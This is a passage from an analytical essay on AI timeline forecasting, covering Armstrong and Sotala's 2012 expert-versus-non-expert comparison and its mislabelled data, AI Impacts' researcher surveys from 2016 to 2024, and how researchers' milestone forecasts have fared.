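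Even if research on expert judgement gives us reason to doubt experts' predictions of when AI will arrive, it doesn't show that non-experts predict better. Armstrong and Sotala point out that non-experts face all the same problems and give us no reason to trust them in the first place. They recommend judging a non-expert's forecast without knowing who made it. If that isn't possible, readers can ask whether they would find the forecast equally convincing from the Archbishop of Canterbury or the Unabomber.

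They also distinguish insight from steady work, or "grind", which people can predict fairly well. Release dates for video games are often too optimistic but rarely absurd, even though making a game takes a lot of creativity. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, has been a successful forecast because the efforts of many engineers average out.

Insight is harder to predict than steady work. One of Armstrong and Sotala's examples is the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture from 1859. Mathematicians seldom predict when someone will solve a major problem, because they know insight is unpredictable. Forecasters who date human-level AI by extrapolating computing power, as Moravec and Waltz did in the 1980s, treat it as steady work. Armstrong and Sotala object that these forecasters often fail to show that AI needs no new insights.

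Many small insights can be almost as predictable as steady work. Suppose that human-level AI needs one breakthrough, which is equally likely to come at any time and takes 20 years on average. The standard deviation of the wait is also 20 years, so the average is a poor guide to the date. If AI instead needs 25 smaller breakthroughs, one after another, each taking 0.8 years on average, the total wait still averages 20 years, but its standard deviation is only 20/√25 = 4 years.

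This helps only if forecasters know roughly how many breakthroughs remain and how quickly they come. AI researchers should have an advantage because they know which problems their methods have failed to solve. But they can also get this wrong. Dreyfus recognised the limits of 1960s methods before most of the field did.

### Whether forecasting skill needs feedback

Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply to intuition, but people can also forecast by calculation. An astronomer can predict an eclipse a century ahead because the theory has passed many other tests. Armstrong and Sotala partly accept this, since they advise readers to look for experts who present their forecasts as explicit models. AI has no theory nearly as well tested. Someone who extrapolates computing power still has to guess how much of it human-level AI would need, and gets no feedback on that guess.

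The nuclear weapons specialists are a better counterexample, because they beat the generalists even though they cannot have had much feedback on 25-year forecasts. However, they could learn from countries that had built a bomb and from others, such as Sweden and Argentina, that had abandoned their programmes. AI researchers have no earlier case of human-level AI to study. The premise is therefore too strong as a general rule, but it is more plausible for AI dates than for most forecasts.

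### Feedback from intermediate milestones

AI researchers do get feedback on smaller questions, such as whether an AI system will reach a certain score on a benchmark within a year. Armstrong and Sotala agree that forecasters can test themselves on such questions, and that a good record is some evidence that an expert knows the subject. They complain that surprisingly few of the people who had predicted when human-level AI would arrive had tried this.

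It is less clear that skill at forecasting milestones carries over to predicting the date of human-level AI. Kahneman and Klein describe financial analysts who can judge whether a company will do well but not whether its shares are underpriced. Kahneman thought success at short-term tasks often makes professionals overconfident about long-term ones, where feedback is late and ambiguous.

Chess shows how this could happen in AI. A researcher who correctly predicted Deep Blue's victory in 1997 would have had good reason to feel confident, but would have learned very little about when machines could do everything else. Milestones that cover more of what people can do are more informative, so this reply to Armstrong and Sotala should become stronger as AI approaches human level.

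### Inside information and technical knowledge

Researchers at AI companies also know about unpublished results and research plans. This should help them predict what AI will be able to do over the next few months. It should help less with dates decades away, since no company has detailed plans that far ahead.

The closest evidence on what specialists can do with private information is weak. It comes from the intelligence analysts, whose classified information gave them no clear advantage when both groups used prediction markets. In a comment on Arb's review, one reader pointed out that the analysts may have been forecasting outside their specialities. An expert on politics in the Horn of Africa, for instance, might have been predicting the price of the rouble.

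Technical knowledge may also help more in forecasting AI than in forecasting politics. Most educated people learn roughly how elections and wars work from the news, and they can use many past cases to estimate how often such events happen. They learn much less from the news about how AI systems work, and there are fewer similar cases to count. Arb argues that forecasters need to understand machine learning to predict how AI systems' abilities will grow. It therefore thought expertise might help more in this field, but it had only 40% confidence in its conclusion.

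The long-range forecasts fit this idea. Specialists had an advantage on nuclear weapons, where it helps to know about centrifuges and enriched uranium, but not on borders. But two topics are too few to establish a pattern, and nuclear weapons differ from borders in many other ways.

### Narrow specialists and optimistic builders

An AI expert's technical knowledge usually covers one part of the field. The date of human-level AI may depend on chips, electricity, investment and several lines of research, and an expert on one of these may know little about the others. Such experts may not notice how much they don't know. In Tetlock's study, as Collins summarises it, expertise increased people's confidence more than their accuracy.

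People who build things also tend to be too optimistic about when they will finish. Armstrong and Sotala note that managers are often good at estimating how long a project will take if they are not directly involved. AI researchers are directly involved, and those at companies may also have money and reputations that depend on rapid progress.

This bias is not inevitable. Tetlock and colleagues expected specialists on nuclear weapons to exaggerate the danger that made their own work important, but the specialists overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons less than the other forecasters did. If Todd is right, most AI experts underestimated the past eighteen months of progress. It would therefore be a mistake to add a few years to researchers' dates on the assumption that they are always too early.

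Armstrong and Sotala also compared 95 published dates for human-level AI and believed the results confirmed the feedback argument.

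## The 2012 finding of no difference and the error behind it

The claim that AI experts predict the date of human-level AI no better than other people comes largely from Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). The paper used a database of 257 predictions that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had compiled from the literature since 1950 for the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Wang and Potter counted even philosophical arguments as predictions, such as the claim that computers cannot think because they have no bodies. Only 95 of the predictions gave a date for human-level AI, and Armstrong and Sotala compared those.

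### How 95 statements became 95 dates

Very few of the 95 statements named a year and attached a probability to it. Armstrong therefore reduced each one to a single "median" year. Armstrong, in *AI timeline prediction data*, gives the rules:

| What the source gave | Year Armstrong recorded |
|---|---|
| A range, such as 2030 to 2045 | The midpoint, rounded down (2037) |
| A year with a 50% probability | That year |
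| The answers of several experts | The median expert's answer |
| Only a date for AI below or far above human level | That date, unchanged |

Vague statements needed more judgement. "Within thirty years" could mean a range with its midpoint 15 years ahead, or a deadline 30 years ahead. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* points out that people who expect AI "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" probably mean much the same thing, but their predictions could be recorded 50 years apart under these rules. Armstrong released a copy of the data without his estimates and encouraged readers to make their own. One of the 95 predictions was his own, from 2007, that human-level AI would arrive in 2207. He counted it as a non-expert's prediction, though he no longer stood by it.

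The last step was to split the predictions into 62 by "experts" and 33 by "non-experts". Armstrong and Sotala described the experts as people with expertise in relevant fields, including AI research and software development. The non-experts were supposed to be journalists, writers and amateurs.

### What Armstrong and Sotala found

The 2012 paper measured the number of years between when each prediction was made and the date it gave. This gap was 16 to 25 years in 21 of the 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%). The paper described the charts for the two groups as almost identical and reported no indication that experts added anything of value.

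The charts did differ a little. In his blog post *AI timeline predictions* (2012), published three months before the paper, Armstrong noted that amateurs were relatively more likely to predict AI more than 75 years away. The experts' chart also had a small rise at 50 years that the amateurs' chart lacked.

Experts disagreed widely, and their dates were often 50 years apart. Armstrong and Sotala took this as strong evidence that experts were not making good predictions. This is a fair judgement of individual experts, since most of them must be wrong by many years, but we can infer little from it about how accurate their median will be.

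The deadlines of 15 predictions had already passed without human-level AI. Most of these predictions dated from before the slump in AI research in the 1980s and 1990s. The chart of failed predictions resembled the other two, so Armstrong and Sotala thought it likely that recent predictions suffered from the same biases.

### Testing the conclusion with the labels accepted

Suppose for now that all 95 labels were correct. The share of predictions 16 to 25 years ahead was 5.5 percentage points higher among non-experts. If we treat the two groups as random samples, the 95% confidence interval for that gap runs from about −15 to +26 points, so the data are compatible with non-experts being either much more or considerably less likely than experts to choose this range. This interval is too narrow, because some people appear in the database several times and their predictions are not independent.

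Armstrong and Sotala would have needed about 360 predictions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of ten points, but they had only 62 and 33. Their failure to find a difference is therefore weak evidence that there was none.

Even a larger sample would not have shown whether experts were more accurate, because two groups can have identical charts and very different accuracy. The invented researchers and journalists, who gave the same three dates for different tasks, are an example. Armstrong and Sotala conceded that the resemblance did not rule out experts being more accurate, but they thought it a strong hint that both groups arrived at their dates by similar psychological processes.

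Their charts also left out the date of each prediction, which is needed to judge its accuracy. An expert who said in 1960 that AI was 20 years away and a journalist who said the same in 2010 count equally towards the same bar, even though the expert was wrong and the journalist could still be right.

The two groups might also have given similar dates because one copied the other. In a discussion of *How We're Predicting AI — or Failing to* (2012) on the forum LessWrong, someone who had apparently worked with the data remembered many non-experts basing their predictions on what experts had said. Another participant who knew the data had the impression that forecasters rarely quoted each other. A third replied that people can influence each other without being cited, as election forecasters do when they read each other's blogs.

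The comparison with failed predictions has a different problem, which is that the failed predictions were bound to be relatively short-range. A prediction made in 2000 could have failed by 2012 only if the predicted date was less than 12 years away, and one made in 1970 only if it was less than 42 years away. Armstrong had noticed that the longest predictions were missing from the failed group, but explained that nobody in the database had looked more than 50 years ahead before the 1990s. This answers the objection for predictions from the 1950s but not for later ones, since a 45-year prediction from 1970 was still open when the paper appeared.

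AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* adds that comparing failed predictions with all predictions differs from comparing old predictions with new ones. AI Impacts made the second comparison after cleaning the database, and found that the waits people predicted before 2000 were distributed much like those they predicted afterwards. The two distributions differed by at most about 15 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. However, all six predictions from before 1980 gave a wait shorter than the overall median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, the probability that all six would do so is (1/2)⁶, or 1.6%. The earliest forecasters were therefore probably more optimistic than the later ones.

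### Is AI always 15 to 25 years away?

The best-known result after the comparison itself is that people tend to predict AI will arrive in 15 to 25 years. This result doesn't depend on who counted as an expert. Of all 95 predictions, 34 (36%) were for 16 to 25 years ahead. Armstrong was testing a popular joke that new technologies are always 20 to 30 years away, and found that the predictions peaked slightly earlier.

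A cynical explanation is that this range suits forecasters because it is near enough to make their work seem important, but far enough away that nobody can prove them wrong before they retire.

A participant in the LessWrong discussion suggested a more innocent explanation. Many of the predictions were recent, so experts may have been converging on a date. A prediction of 2030 made between 2005 and 2012 was 18 to 25 years ahead, so readers can't tell from a chart of how far ahead people predicted AI whether experts agreed on a date or habitually said "about 20 years".

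Later forecasts can distinguish a habit of saying 20 years from agreement on a date. With the habit, the predicted date should move back by a year every year, while with agreement the date should stay put and the wait should shrink. Forecasts since 2012 don't follow either pattern consistently. Sarma and colleagues report that the median on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, so the wait fell from 50 years to seven. (Metaculus sets a lower bar for AGI than many definitions do.) But the experts and superforecasters whom the Forecasting Research Institute asked in spring 2026 gave medians 24 and 21 years ahead, which fit the habit of saying about 20 years.

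AI Impacts concluded that there was weak evidence that forecasters tend to choose dates around 20 years away, and little evidence that a bias caused this. A forecaster who always predicts human-level AI in 20 years will eventually be right, 20 years before it arrives. The pattern therefore can't show that any particular forecast is wrong, though a forecaster who pushes the date later every year isn't learning much from the delay.

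Armstrong and Sotala also tested the idea that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired*, named this the Maes–Garreau law in 2007, after the MIT researcher Pattie Maes and the writer Joel Garreau. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate when the forecaster would die for 55 predictions. Only 12 of the predicted dates (22%) fell within five years of the estimated date of death.

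If the law were true, a 30-year-old would tend to predict a wait of about 50 years and a 70-year-old about ten, so age and predicted wait would be strongly correlated. AI Impacts found almost no correlation (−0.017). A looser version, in which people merely prefer dates they might live to see, is harder to rule out with these figures. But this part of the study has held up well and removes one reason to dismiss researchers' dates as wishful thinking.

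### The mislabelled column

The error came to light because Armstrong and Sotala had published their data. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the spreadsheet had no column that divided people into experts and non-experts. It did have a set of eight labels for how each person had arrived at a prediction:

- outside view, which means reasoning from similar cases
- causal model
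- non-causal model, such as an extrapolated trend
- philosophical argument
- expert authority
- non-expert authority
- restatement
- unclear

The label "expert authority" applied to 62 predictions and not to the other 33, the same numbers that the paper attributed to experts and non-experts. Sotala suggested that someone must have misread the column as a record of who was an expert, and both authors agreed that their finding was based on this mistake.

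As far as Grace could tell, "expert authority" covered two types of prediction. In one, an expert gave a date on intuition without offering further reasons. In the other, a non-expert relied on what experts had said. An expert who used a model or an argument therefore went into the other group, along with non-experts who had reasoned for themselves. These were the groups that the paper had actually compared:

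| Called "experts" (62) | Called "non-experts" (33) |
|---|---|
| Experts who gave no reasons | Experts who gave reasons |
| Non-experts who relied on experts | Most other non-experts |
| | Restatements and unclear cases |

Five people appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups: the roboticists Rodney Brooks and Hans Moravec, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, and I. J. Good. Kurzweil, for instance, counted as an expert when he only stated a date and as a non-expert when he supported it with a trend in computer hardware. This overlap makes it unsurprising that the two groups gave similar dates.

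These repeated names accounted for only a little over 10% of the data, but Grace found other people who seemed to be in the wrong group. The AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Marcus Hutter were listed as non-experts. The experts included Brad Darrach, the journalist whose *Life* article contained the quotation that Minsky disowned.

Grace had not checked everyone's background, but estimated that about ten of the 95 entries were obviously doubtful as a guide to expertise and another 30 were doubtful for other reasons. If five people in each group had belonged in the other, a real gap of 20 points would have appeared as about 15. Ten wrong labels would therefore have shrunk a large difference but not hidden it. The small sample was at least as serious a problem as the mislabeling.

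The paper did find, unintentionally, that predictions resting on expert authority looked much like the rest. Grace thought this unsurprising because it is fairly random whether people mention their reasons on a given occasion. Kurzweil's date, for example, didn't change much when he brought up hardware.

AI Impacts had already warned in June 2015 that errors in the analysis put the finding in doubt. Grace delayed the full correction, hoping to repeat the comparison with proper labels, but eventually published it without the new comparison to stop people from relying on the original.

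### Sorting the predictions again

AI Impacts had also cleaned the database, removing duplicates, survey results listed as one person's prediction, and repeated predictions by the same person within ten years. It added some predictions that Wang and Potter had missed, bringing the total to 65. The median of Armstrong's dates stayed at 2030.

AI Impacts then sorted the forecasters into AGI researchers, other AI researchers, futurists and everyone else. When Grace sent round the correction, Armstrong used these four groups to make a new chart. The first two columns of figures below are his. He gave only percentages, so the last column shows the smallest whole numbers that fit them:

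| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead | Counts that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 7 and 1 of 13 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 6 and 5 of 22 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 7 and 3 of 15 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 1 and 4 of 8 |
| All | 36% | 22% | 21 and 13 of 58 |

Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse" but saw some patterns. AGI researchers and futurists were similarly optimistic, while the "others" were pessimistic. Every group except the "others" still favoured dates 10 to 25 years away.

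If we count both types of researcher as experts and everyone else as non-experts, 13 of 35 experts (37%) and 8 of 23 non-experts (35%) predicted AI 10 to 25 years ahead. These shares are even closer than the ones in the paper, so correct labels might not have changed the finding of no difference. The two-way split hides differences between the smaller groups because each side combines an optimistic group with a more pessimistic one. Experts and non-experts differ more in how often they predicted AI more than 75 years ahead, which 17% of experts and 30% of non-experts did.

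The new groups are also very small. The 27-point gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers has a 95% interval of roughly −6 to +59, so this comparison alone can't establish that they differ. The full set of their predicted dates gives better evidence. Grace (2015), in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, reports that among predictions made since 2000, about 85% of AGI researchers were more optimistic than the median AI researcher. If the two groups had held the same views, the figure should have been about 50%.

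The sorting was quick and imprecise. A colleague of Grace's did most of it from his knowledge of the field and some searching online. He didn't think he had looked at the dates first, but he probably knew some of them already. Grace also suspected he might have been more likely to call someone a futurist if they sounded confident about futuristic technology. If so, part of the gap between futurists and "others" came from the sorting rather than from a difference in what they knew.

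The regrouped data therefore suggest that people in different fields give different dates. We can't yet judge whose dates are more accurate, because the recent groups' medians, which range from 2031 to 2101, are all in the future.

Predictions made before 2000 aren't a fair test of which group forecast better. According to AI Impacts, the median prediction was 1988 among AI researchers, 2031 among futurists and 2036 among others, so only the AI researchers' median has turned out to be wrong so far. But there were just seven AI researchers, and they made their predictions much earlier than most of the futurists did. People have tended to predict similar waits whenever they were asked, so earlier predictions tended to give earlier dates.

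### Why AGI researchers might give earlier dates

Grace considered three explanations for the gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers. AGI researchers may be close enough to the work to see that human-level AI is coming soon. They may underestimate how long their own projects will take, as most people do. Or optimists may be more likely to take up AGI research.

These explanations imply different patterns in the predictions. If AGI researchers underestimate their own projects, their predicted waits for AGI might all be shorter by the same proportion. If optimists choose to enter the field, AGI researchers' dates should look like the early part of the range of other AI researchers' dates. If AGI researchers know more, their dates might cluster more tightly. But there were so few predictions that Grace found all three patterns roughly fitted the data.

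The third explanation requires no mistake by anyone in particular. Imagine 1,000 equally well-informed AI researchers whose average forecast is 2050. The 100 most optimistic, whose average is 2030, move into AGI research. The average among the remaining 900 rises to about 2052. Nobody has learned anything or changed their mind, but the two groups' averages are now 22 years apart. Almost all of that gap comes from the AGI researchers' average being 20 years earlier than the original one, because theirs is the smaller group.

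The two-decade estimate of this bias comes from AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, which compares AGI researchers with other AI researchers. It also suggests that AI researchers might differ from everyone else by several decades more. AI Impacts took both figures from the gaps between the groups' median dates rather than measuring the bias independently, and assumed that selection could explain at most the whole gap. If AGI researchers gave earlier dates because they knew more, the bias could be close to zero. AI Impacts says that expertise is hard to rule out as an explanation.

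Anyone who subtracts this bias from AGI researchers' dates is therefore assuming that the gap comes from bias rather than superior insight, and anyone who treats the gap as proof of superior insight is assuming the opposite.

### Why published dates might be too early

Researchers who have entered the field also choose whether to publish a date. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives several reasons why those who expect AI soon are more likely to publish one. Their warning is more urgent, and publishers may find it more interesting. People also tend to state views they think others don't share, though this should encourage very late dates as well as very early ones.

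The way people collect predictions can add to the problem. Suppose ten authors write books about the year 2050, and each expects human-level AI in a different decade of the century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, and the rest may not. A researcher who searches the books for predictions would find only the early dates.

The original database had a similar problem. Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor had bet on whether a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. The database recorded Kurzweil's view that one would, but not Kapor's view that none would. It also contained several predictions of 70 years from a survey that seems to have asked whether AI would arrive within 70 years, much later or never. The database recorded only the people who chose 70 years. AI Impacts tried to correct these errors in its own version.

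Surveys should suffer less from these biases, because respondents don't need a striking opinion to take part. AI Impacts compared seven surveys and sets of interviews with public statements by similar people. It could compare single median dates in four cases. The survey median was later in three of these, by 7, 11 and 23 years, and two years earlier in the fourth. The other three cases were within the range that AI Impacts expected. From these comparisons, it estimated that publication makes dates less than a decade earlier, although the groups were only roughly similar.

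MIRI, whose predecessor had paid for the database, also warned that people who thought AI was imminent were probably more likely to appear in it. Michie's 1972 poll, in which most respondents were more cautious than the field's famous optimists, is consistent with this. The 95 predictions were therefore a poor sample of expert opinion, even if they were labelled correctly.

### How the claim outlived its correction

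Later accounts began to overstate the finding before anyone discovered the error. The paper reported that experts and non-experts gave similar dates. In February 2013, Armstrong wrote a follow-up post on Sotala's behalf, *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, and described this as little difference in predictive accuracy, which the study had not measured. Armstrong, Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh again called expert judgement on AI dates poor in a later paper, according to Armstrong's *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014). The academic publisher Springer reprinted the original study in 2015, a year before Grace's correction, so some writers now cite it as a 2015 work.

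The claim reappeared in January 2024, when Grace and colleagues released their survey of 2,778 AI researchers. The website BreezyScroll reported that, according to research from 2012, AI experts' long-term predictions "were no more accurate than non-expert public opinion". This changed the finding, because Armstrong and Sotala had compared predicted dates rather than accuracy, and their non-experts were supposed to be journalists, writers and amateurs who had published predictions rather than members of the public answering a poll.

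BreezyScroll probably took much of its article from *New Scientist*. The article includes a quotation from Grace that the Washington Examiner's *AI 'superintelligence' would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* (2024) credits to *New Scientist*. The Examiner's article does not mention the 2012 study.

BreezyScroll placed the claim directly after remarks by Émile Torres, a researcher at Case Western Reserve University, who told readers not to panic about the survey and said that surveys of AI experts "don't have a good track record". *New Scientist* quoted Torres (Case Western Reserve University, 2024). BreezyScroll did not attribute the sentence about the 2012 study to Torres, so a journalist may have added the comparison with public opinion. The article cast doubt on Grace's own survey by using a finding that Grace had corrected more than seven years earlier.

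A more careful publication made the same mistake in 2026. In their review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues quote the original conclusion that expert forecasts were "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions", citing the 2015 reprint, but don't mention the correction. They are more cautious about the 15-to-25-year pattern, which they say comes from a limited dataset. Elsewhere they cite AI Impacts, which published Grace's correction, for the point that optimists may be over-represented among researchers.

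Language models wrote most of the first draft of the RAND review, and human researchers then checked and revised it. It would be unfair to blame the models for the error without knowing who added the citation. The quotation is accurate, so anyone checking it would have had to look beyond the original paper, to later work on the same data, to find the error.

The mistake does little harm to the review's wider argument, whose main points do not rely on the 2012 comparison. Sarma and colleagues distrust specific dates mainly because AGI has not arrived and nobody has a record of predicting it correctly. They also say it is unclear whether knowledge of AI or skill at forecasting matters more.

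## Surveys of AI researchers and the public from 2016 to 2024

Surveys include people who would not otherwise have published a forecast, but organisers can bias the result by asking an unusual group. At a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth workshop, 123 people answered a poll on when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of these, 41% said never and another 41% said in more than 50 years. In 2009, 21 people at an AGI conference thought there was an even chance that AI would do research worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2045.

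Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, describe both polls and a larger one that they ran in 2012 and 2013. They asked four groups when there would be a 50% chance of machines that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person:

| Group | Answered | Response rate | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|
| People at two AGI conferences | 72 | 65% | 2040 |
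| People at a conference on the philosophy of AI | 43 | 49% | 2048 |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 | 29% | 2050 |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 | 10% | 2050 |

The overall median in Müller and Bostrom's survey was 2040, largely because 42% of the answers came from people at the AGI conferences, who gave the earliest dates and were the most willing to reply. If the survey had included only the most-cited authors, the median would have been 2050.

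### How AI Impacts chose its respondents

AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, with nearly identical questions. It writes to everyone who recently published at certain leading AI venues and whose address it can find, rather than deciding case by case who counts as an expert. It used two venues in 2016 and 2022, and six in 2023 and 2024.

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that the team found addresses for 20,066 authors for the third survey. Of these addresses, 18,459 worked, and the team received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. It had first tried the survey on two random groups of about a thousand people, offering payment to only one group, and then decided to pay everyone $50. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" to avoid especially attracting people with strong views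 on AI's dangers.

The 85% who did not answer may still have had different views. AI Impacts looked up many of them and found that authors with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as the average person it contacted, and people who did their undergraduate degrees in Asia were 84% as likely. Those who studied in Asia expected HLMI about 11 years earlier than the others did, so a survey that everyone answered might have given a slightly earlier date.

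### The dates researchers gave

AI Impacts defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It also asks about "full automation of labour", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. The table gives the year by which researchers as a group saw a 50% chance of each:

| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
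|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The fourth survey had 1,580 respondents. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* carries the subtitle "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

The HLMI date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, and then by 13 years in the 14 months before the 2023 survey, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. Most researchers in the field had probably changed their minds. AI Impacts had also tripled the number of venues it drew respondents from, but *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the extra venues made no notable difference to opinion.

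Researchers did not change their forecasts consistently. Both surveys asked about the same 32 narrower tasks, and researchers' dates for these moved only one year earlier on average, with 11 of the 32 moving later. Most of the tasks were expected within ten years, so their dates had less room to move. But the expected wait for HLMI had shrunk by about a third, and the same proportional reduction in a seven-year wait would be more than two years.

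### Every task and every occupation

In the 2016 survey, researchers predicted that every occupation would be automated 77 years after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The gap was 104 years in the 2022 survey and 69 years in the 2023 survey. Such gaps are very hard to make sense of, because occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation too.

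The two dates come from different people, but AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the people who answered one should have had much the same views as those who answered the other. Other differences between the questions may have contributed:

- Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption.
- People who got the occupations question first had to date the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to go. Thinking about hard cases may have made them more cautious.
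- Some may have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks".
- Some may have dated when employers would adopt the machines, although the question asked only when they would be feasible.

The jobs that respondents named as likely to go last were most often in computing and mathematics.

In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the writer Scott Alexander suggests that most respondents had no settled view and made up an answer on the spot. He compares this to a 2010 poll in which more people supported the right of "gays" to serve in the military than the right of "homosexuals". A slight change of wording can sway people, but only if they have no firm opinion. Many of the researchers worked on computer vision or robot arms and may never have thought about when machines would be able to do everything.

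A second framing effect depends on whether the question asks for years or probabilities. AI Impacts asked half of the respondents for the years by which HLMI would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely. It asked the other half how likely HLMI was by each of three given years. In 2023, the first group's answers put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away. The same thing happened with narrower tasks. In 2016, researchers asked for a year gave one kind of image recognition a 50% chance by 2020, while those asked for a probability gave it a 50% chance by 2026.

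These effects limit what surveys can show about experts and other people. If two groups answer differently worded questions, a gap of 20 years between them could come entirely from the wording. The effects also suggest that many researchers' dates aren't based on a worked-out view of the technology, which any expert advantage would require. But wording doesn't explain the 13-year shift, because AI Impacts used both versions each time. Even the longer of the two 2023 forecasts, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years.

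### How individual answers become one date

Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, such as 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2080. AI Impacts fits a gamma distribution, a smooth curve that starts at the present and can have a long tail into the future, to each respondent's three points. It then averages all the curves year by year. Each date in the table is the year in which this average reaches 50%, not the median of the years that respondents wrote down.

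Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps, fitting and combining, involve judgement. The fitted curve matters most for people who give low probabilities. If a researcher says that HLMI is 5% likely within 10 years, 10% within 20 and 20% within 40, the year when it becomes 50% likely depends on the shape of the curve. The 2116 date for every occupation also depends on that shape. It is 93 years after the survey, and respondents who had to give probabilities for set years were usually asked about years no more than 50 years away.

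Averaging also gives a different answer from taking the median. If three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2050 at 60%, 50% and 5%, the median is 50% but the average is 38%. The averaged curve will reach 50% some time after 2050, even though two of the three researchers put the chance by 2050 at 50% or higher.

In Müller and Bostrom's poll, the median of respondents' 50% dates was 2040, but the mean was 2081, because respondents could choose any year up to 5000 and a few chose very distant ones. Both figures exclude the seven people who answered "never".

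AI Impacts' method is less sensitive to extreme answers, because nobody can pull the average probability for a year below zero. AI Impacts' choice to weight the two question versions equally matters more. The 2023 headline date was 2047, but it would have been about 2040 using only the version that asks for years and about 2057 using only the version that asks for probabilities. Small changes to the code and data cleaning moved the 2022 date from 2059 to 2060, which is as much as opinion appeared to move in the previous six years.

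### Scoring the milestones from 2016

HLMI has not arrived, but researchers' forecasts for narrower tasks can be checked sooner. The 2016 survey covered 32 such tasks, from folding laundry to writing a best-selling novel. In 2023, Alexander compared the researchers' median dates with what had happened and judged that, on the whole, they had got the pace of AI "just right". They had expected AI to play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2019 and to write a good high school history essay in 2023, and he graded both forecasts as exactly correct. He counted six milestones that came earlier than expected and six that came later or were overdue.

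This result depends heavily on who is grading, as Alexander acknowledged, and his tables are inconsistent. In the first, AI had learned by 2021 to turn a video into a 3D model of the scene, and by 2022 to transcribe accented speech as well as a person. In the later tables, it had done neither. The first table also contains eight milestones that were late or overdue, not six, though one was late by only half a year. There were therefore six or four early successes, depending on the table, and seven or eight late or overdue milestones.

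Graders can disagree about whether AI has reached a milestone, as with the video game StarCraft. Researchers expected AI to beat the best human players by 2020. In 2019, DeepMind reported that its program AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of human players. A lenient grader might have counted that as reaching the milestone a year early, but Alexander's table still listed it as unachieved in 2023.

A fairer test uses only the milestones that researchers had dated to 2023 or earlier, because a milestone dated to 2026 could have come early by 2023 but could not yet be late. By Alexander's grading, five of these 11 milestones had happened. Researchers had given each at least an even chance of happening by 2023, so slightly more than half should have happened. They were a little too optimistic about these tasks, though 11 is too few to be sure.

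The 2022 survey's forecasts were much worse. Nine of the 32 milestones had happened by the time Alexander graded it, all of them earlier than the researchers' median date. Eight came so early that the researchers had given them less than a 10% chance of happening by then. Some had happened before the survey began. A program had beaten top poker players in 2019, but respondents in 2022 thought this would take until 2027.

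Respondents may have assumed that AI Impacts would not ask about something AI could already do. That would not explain their forecasts for the five milestones that Alexander's judges credited to ChatGPT, which came out three months after the survey closed. The researchers' median forecasts for these ranged from four to ten years. They were also bad at judging which tasks were easiest for AI. The order in which they expected AI to manage the tasks had a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 with the actual order. They expected AI to manage the video game Angry Birds first, but it had not done so when Alexander wrote.

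Alexander suggests that researchers choose a wait that sounds reasonable for a task of that difficulty, whatever year it is. If so, the 2016 respondents were lucky that AI took off around the dates they had predicted. His tables support this explanation. In 2016, 15 of the 32 median dates were exactly ten years away. In 2022, 16 were exactly five years away and another six were exactly ten. Between the two surveys, the median milestone moved three years later. It would have moved six years if researchers had only repeated their old waits.

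AI Impacts did not ask anyone outside the field to forecast these milestones. Alexander doubted that journalists or history teachers would have forecast the school essay milestone as well as researchers did, but there are no forecasts from them to compare.

### The milestones since 2023

By the end of 2026, 28 of the 32 dates that researchers forecast in 2016 will have passed. AI has improved on some of these milestones since Alexander graded them. A grader today would probably pass AI on translating as well as a fluent amateur, which researchers forecast for 2023, and transcribing accented speech, which they forecast for 2026. Tasks that need a body are more likely to be late. Researchers thought a machine would fold laundry as well as the best human by the middle of 2021, but none could two years later.

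The largest errors are in mathematics. The 2016 and 2022 dates below are medians from Alexander's tables, and those for 2023 come from the averaged curves, so small differences between years mean little.

| Milestone | Survey | Date given | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prove theorems fit for a top mathematics journal | 2016 | 2066 | By 2026 |
| | 2022 | 2037 | By 2026 |
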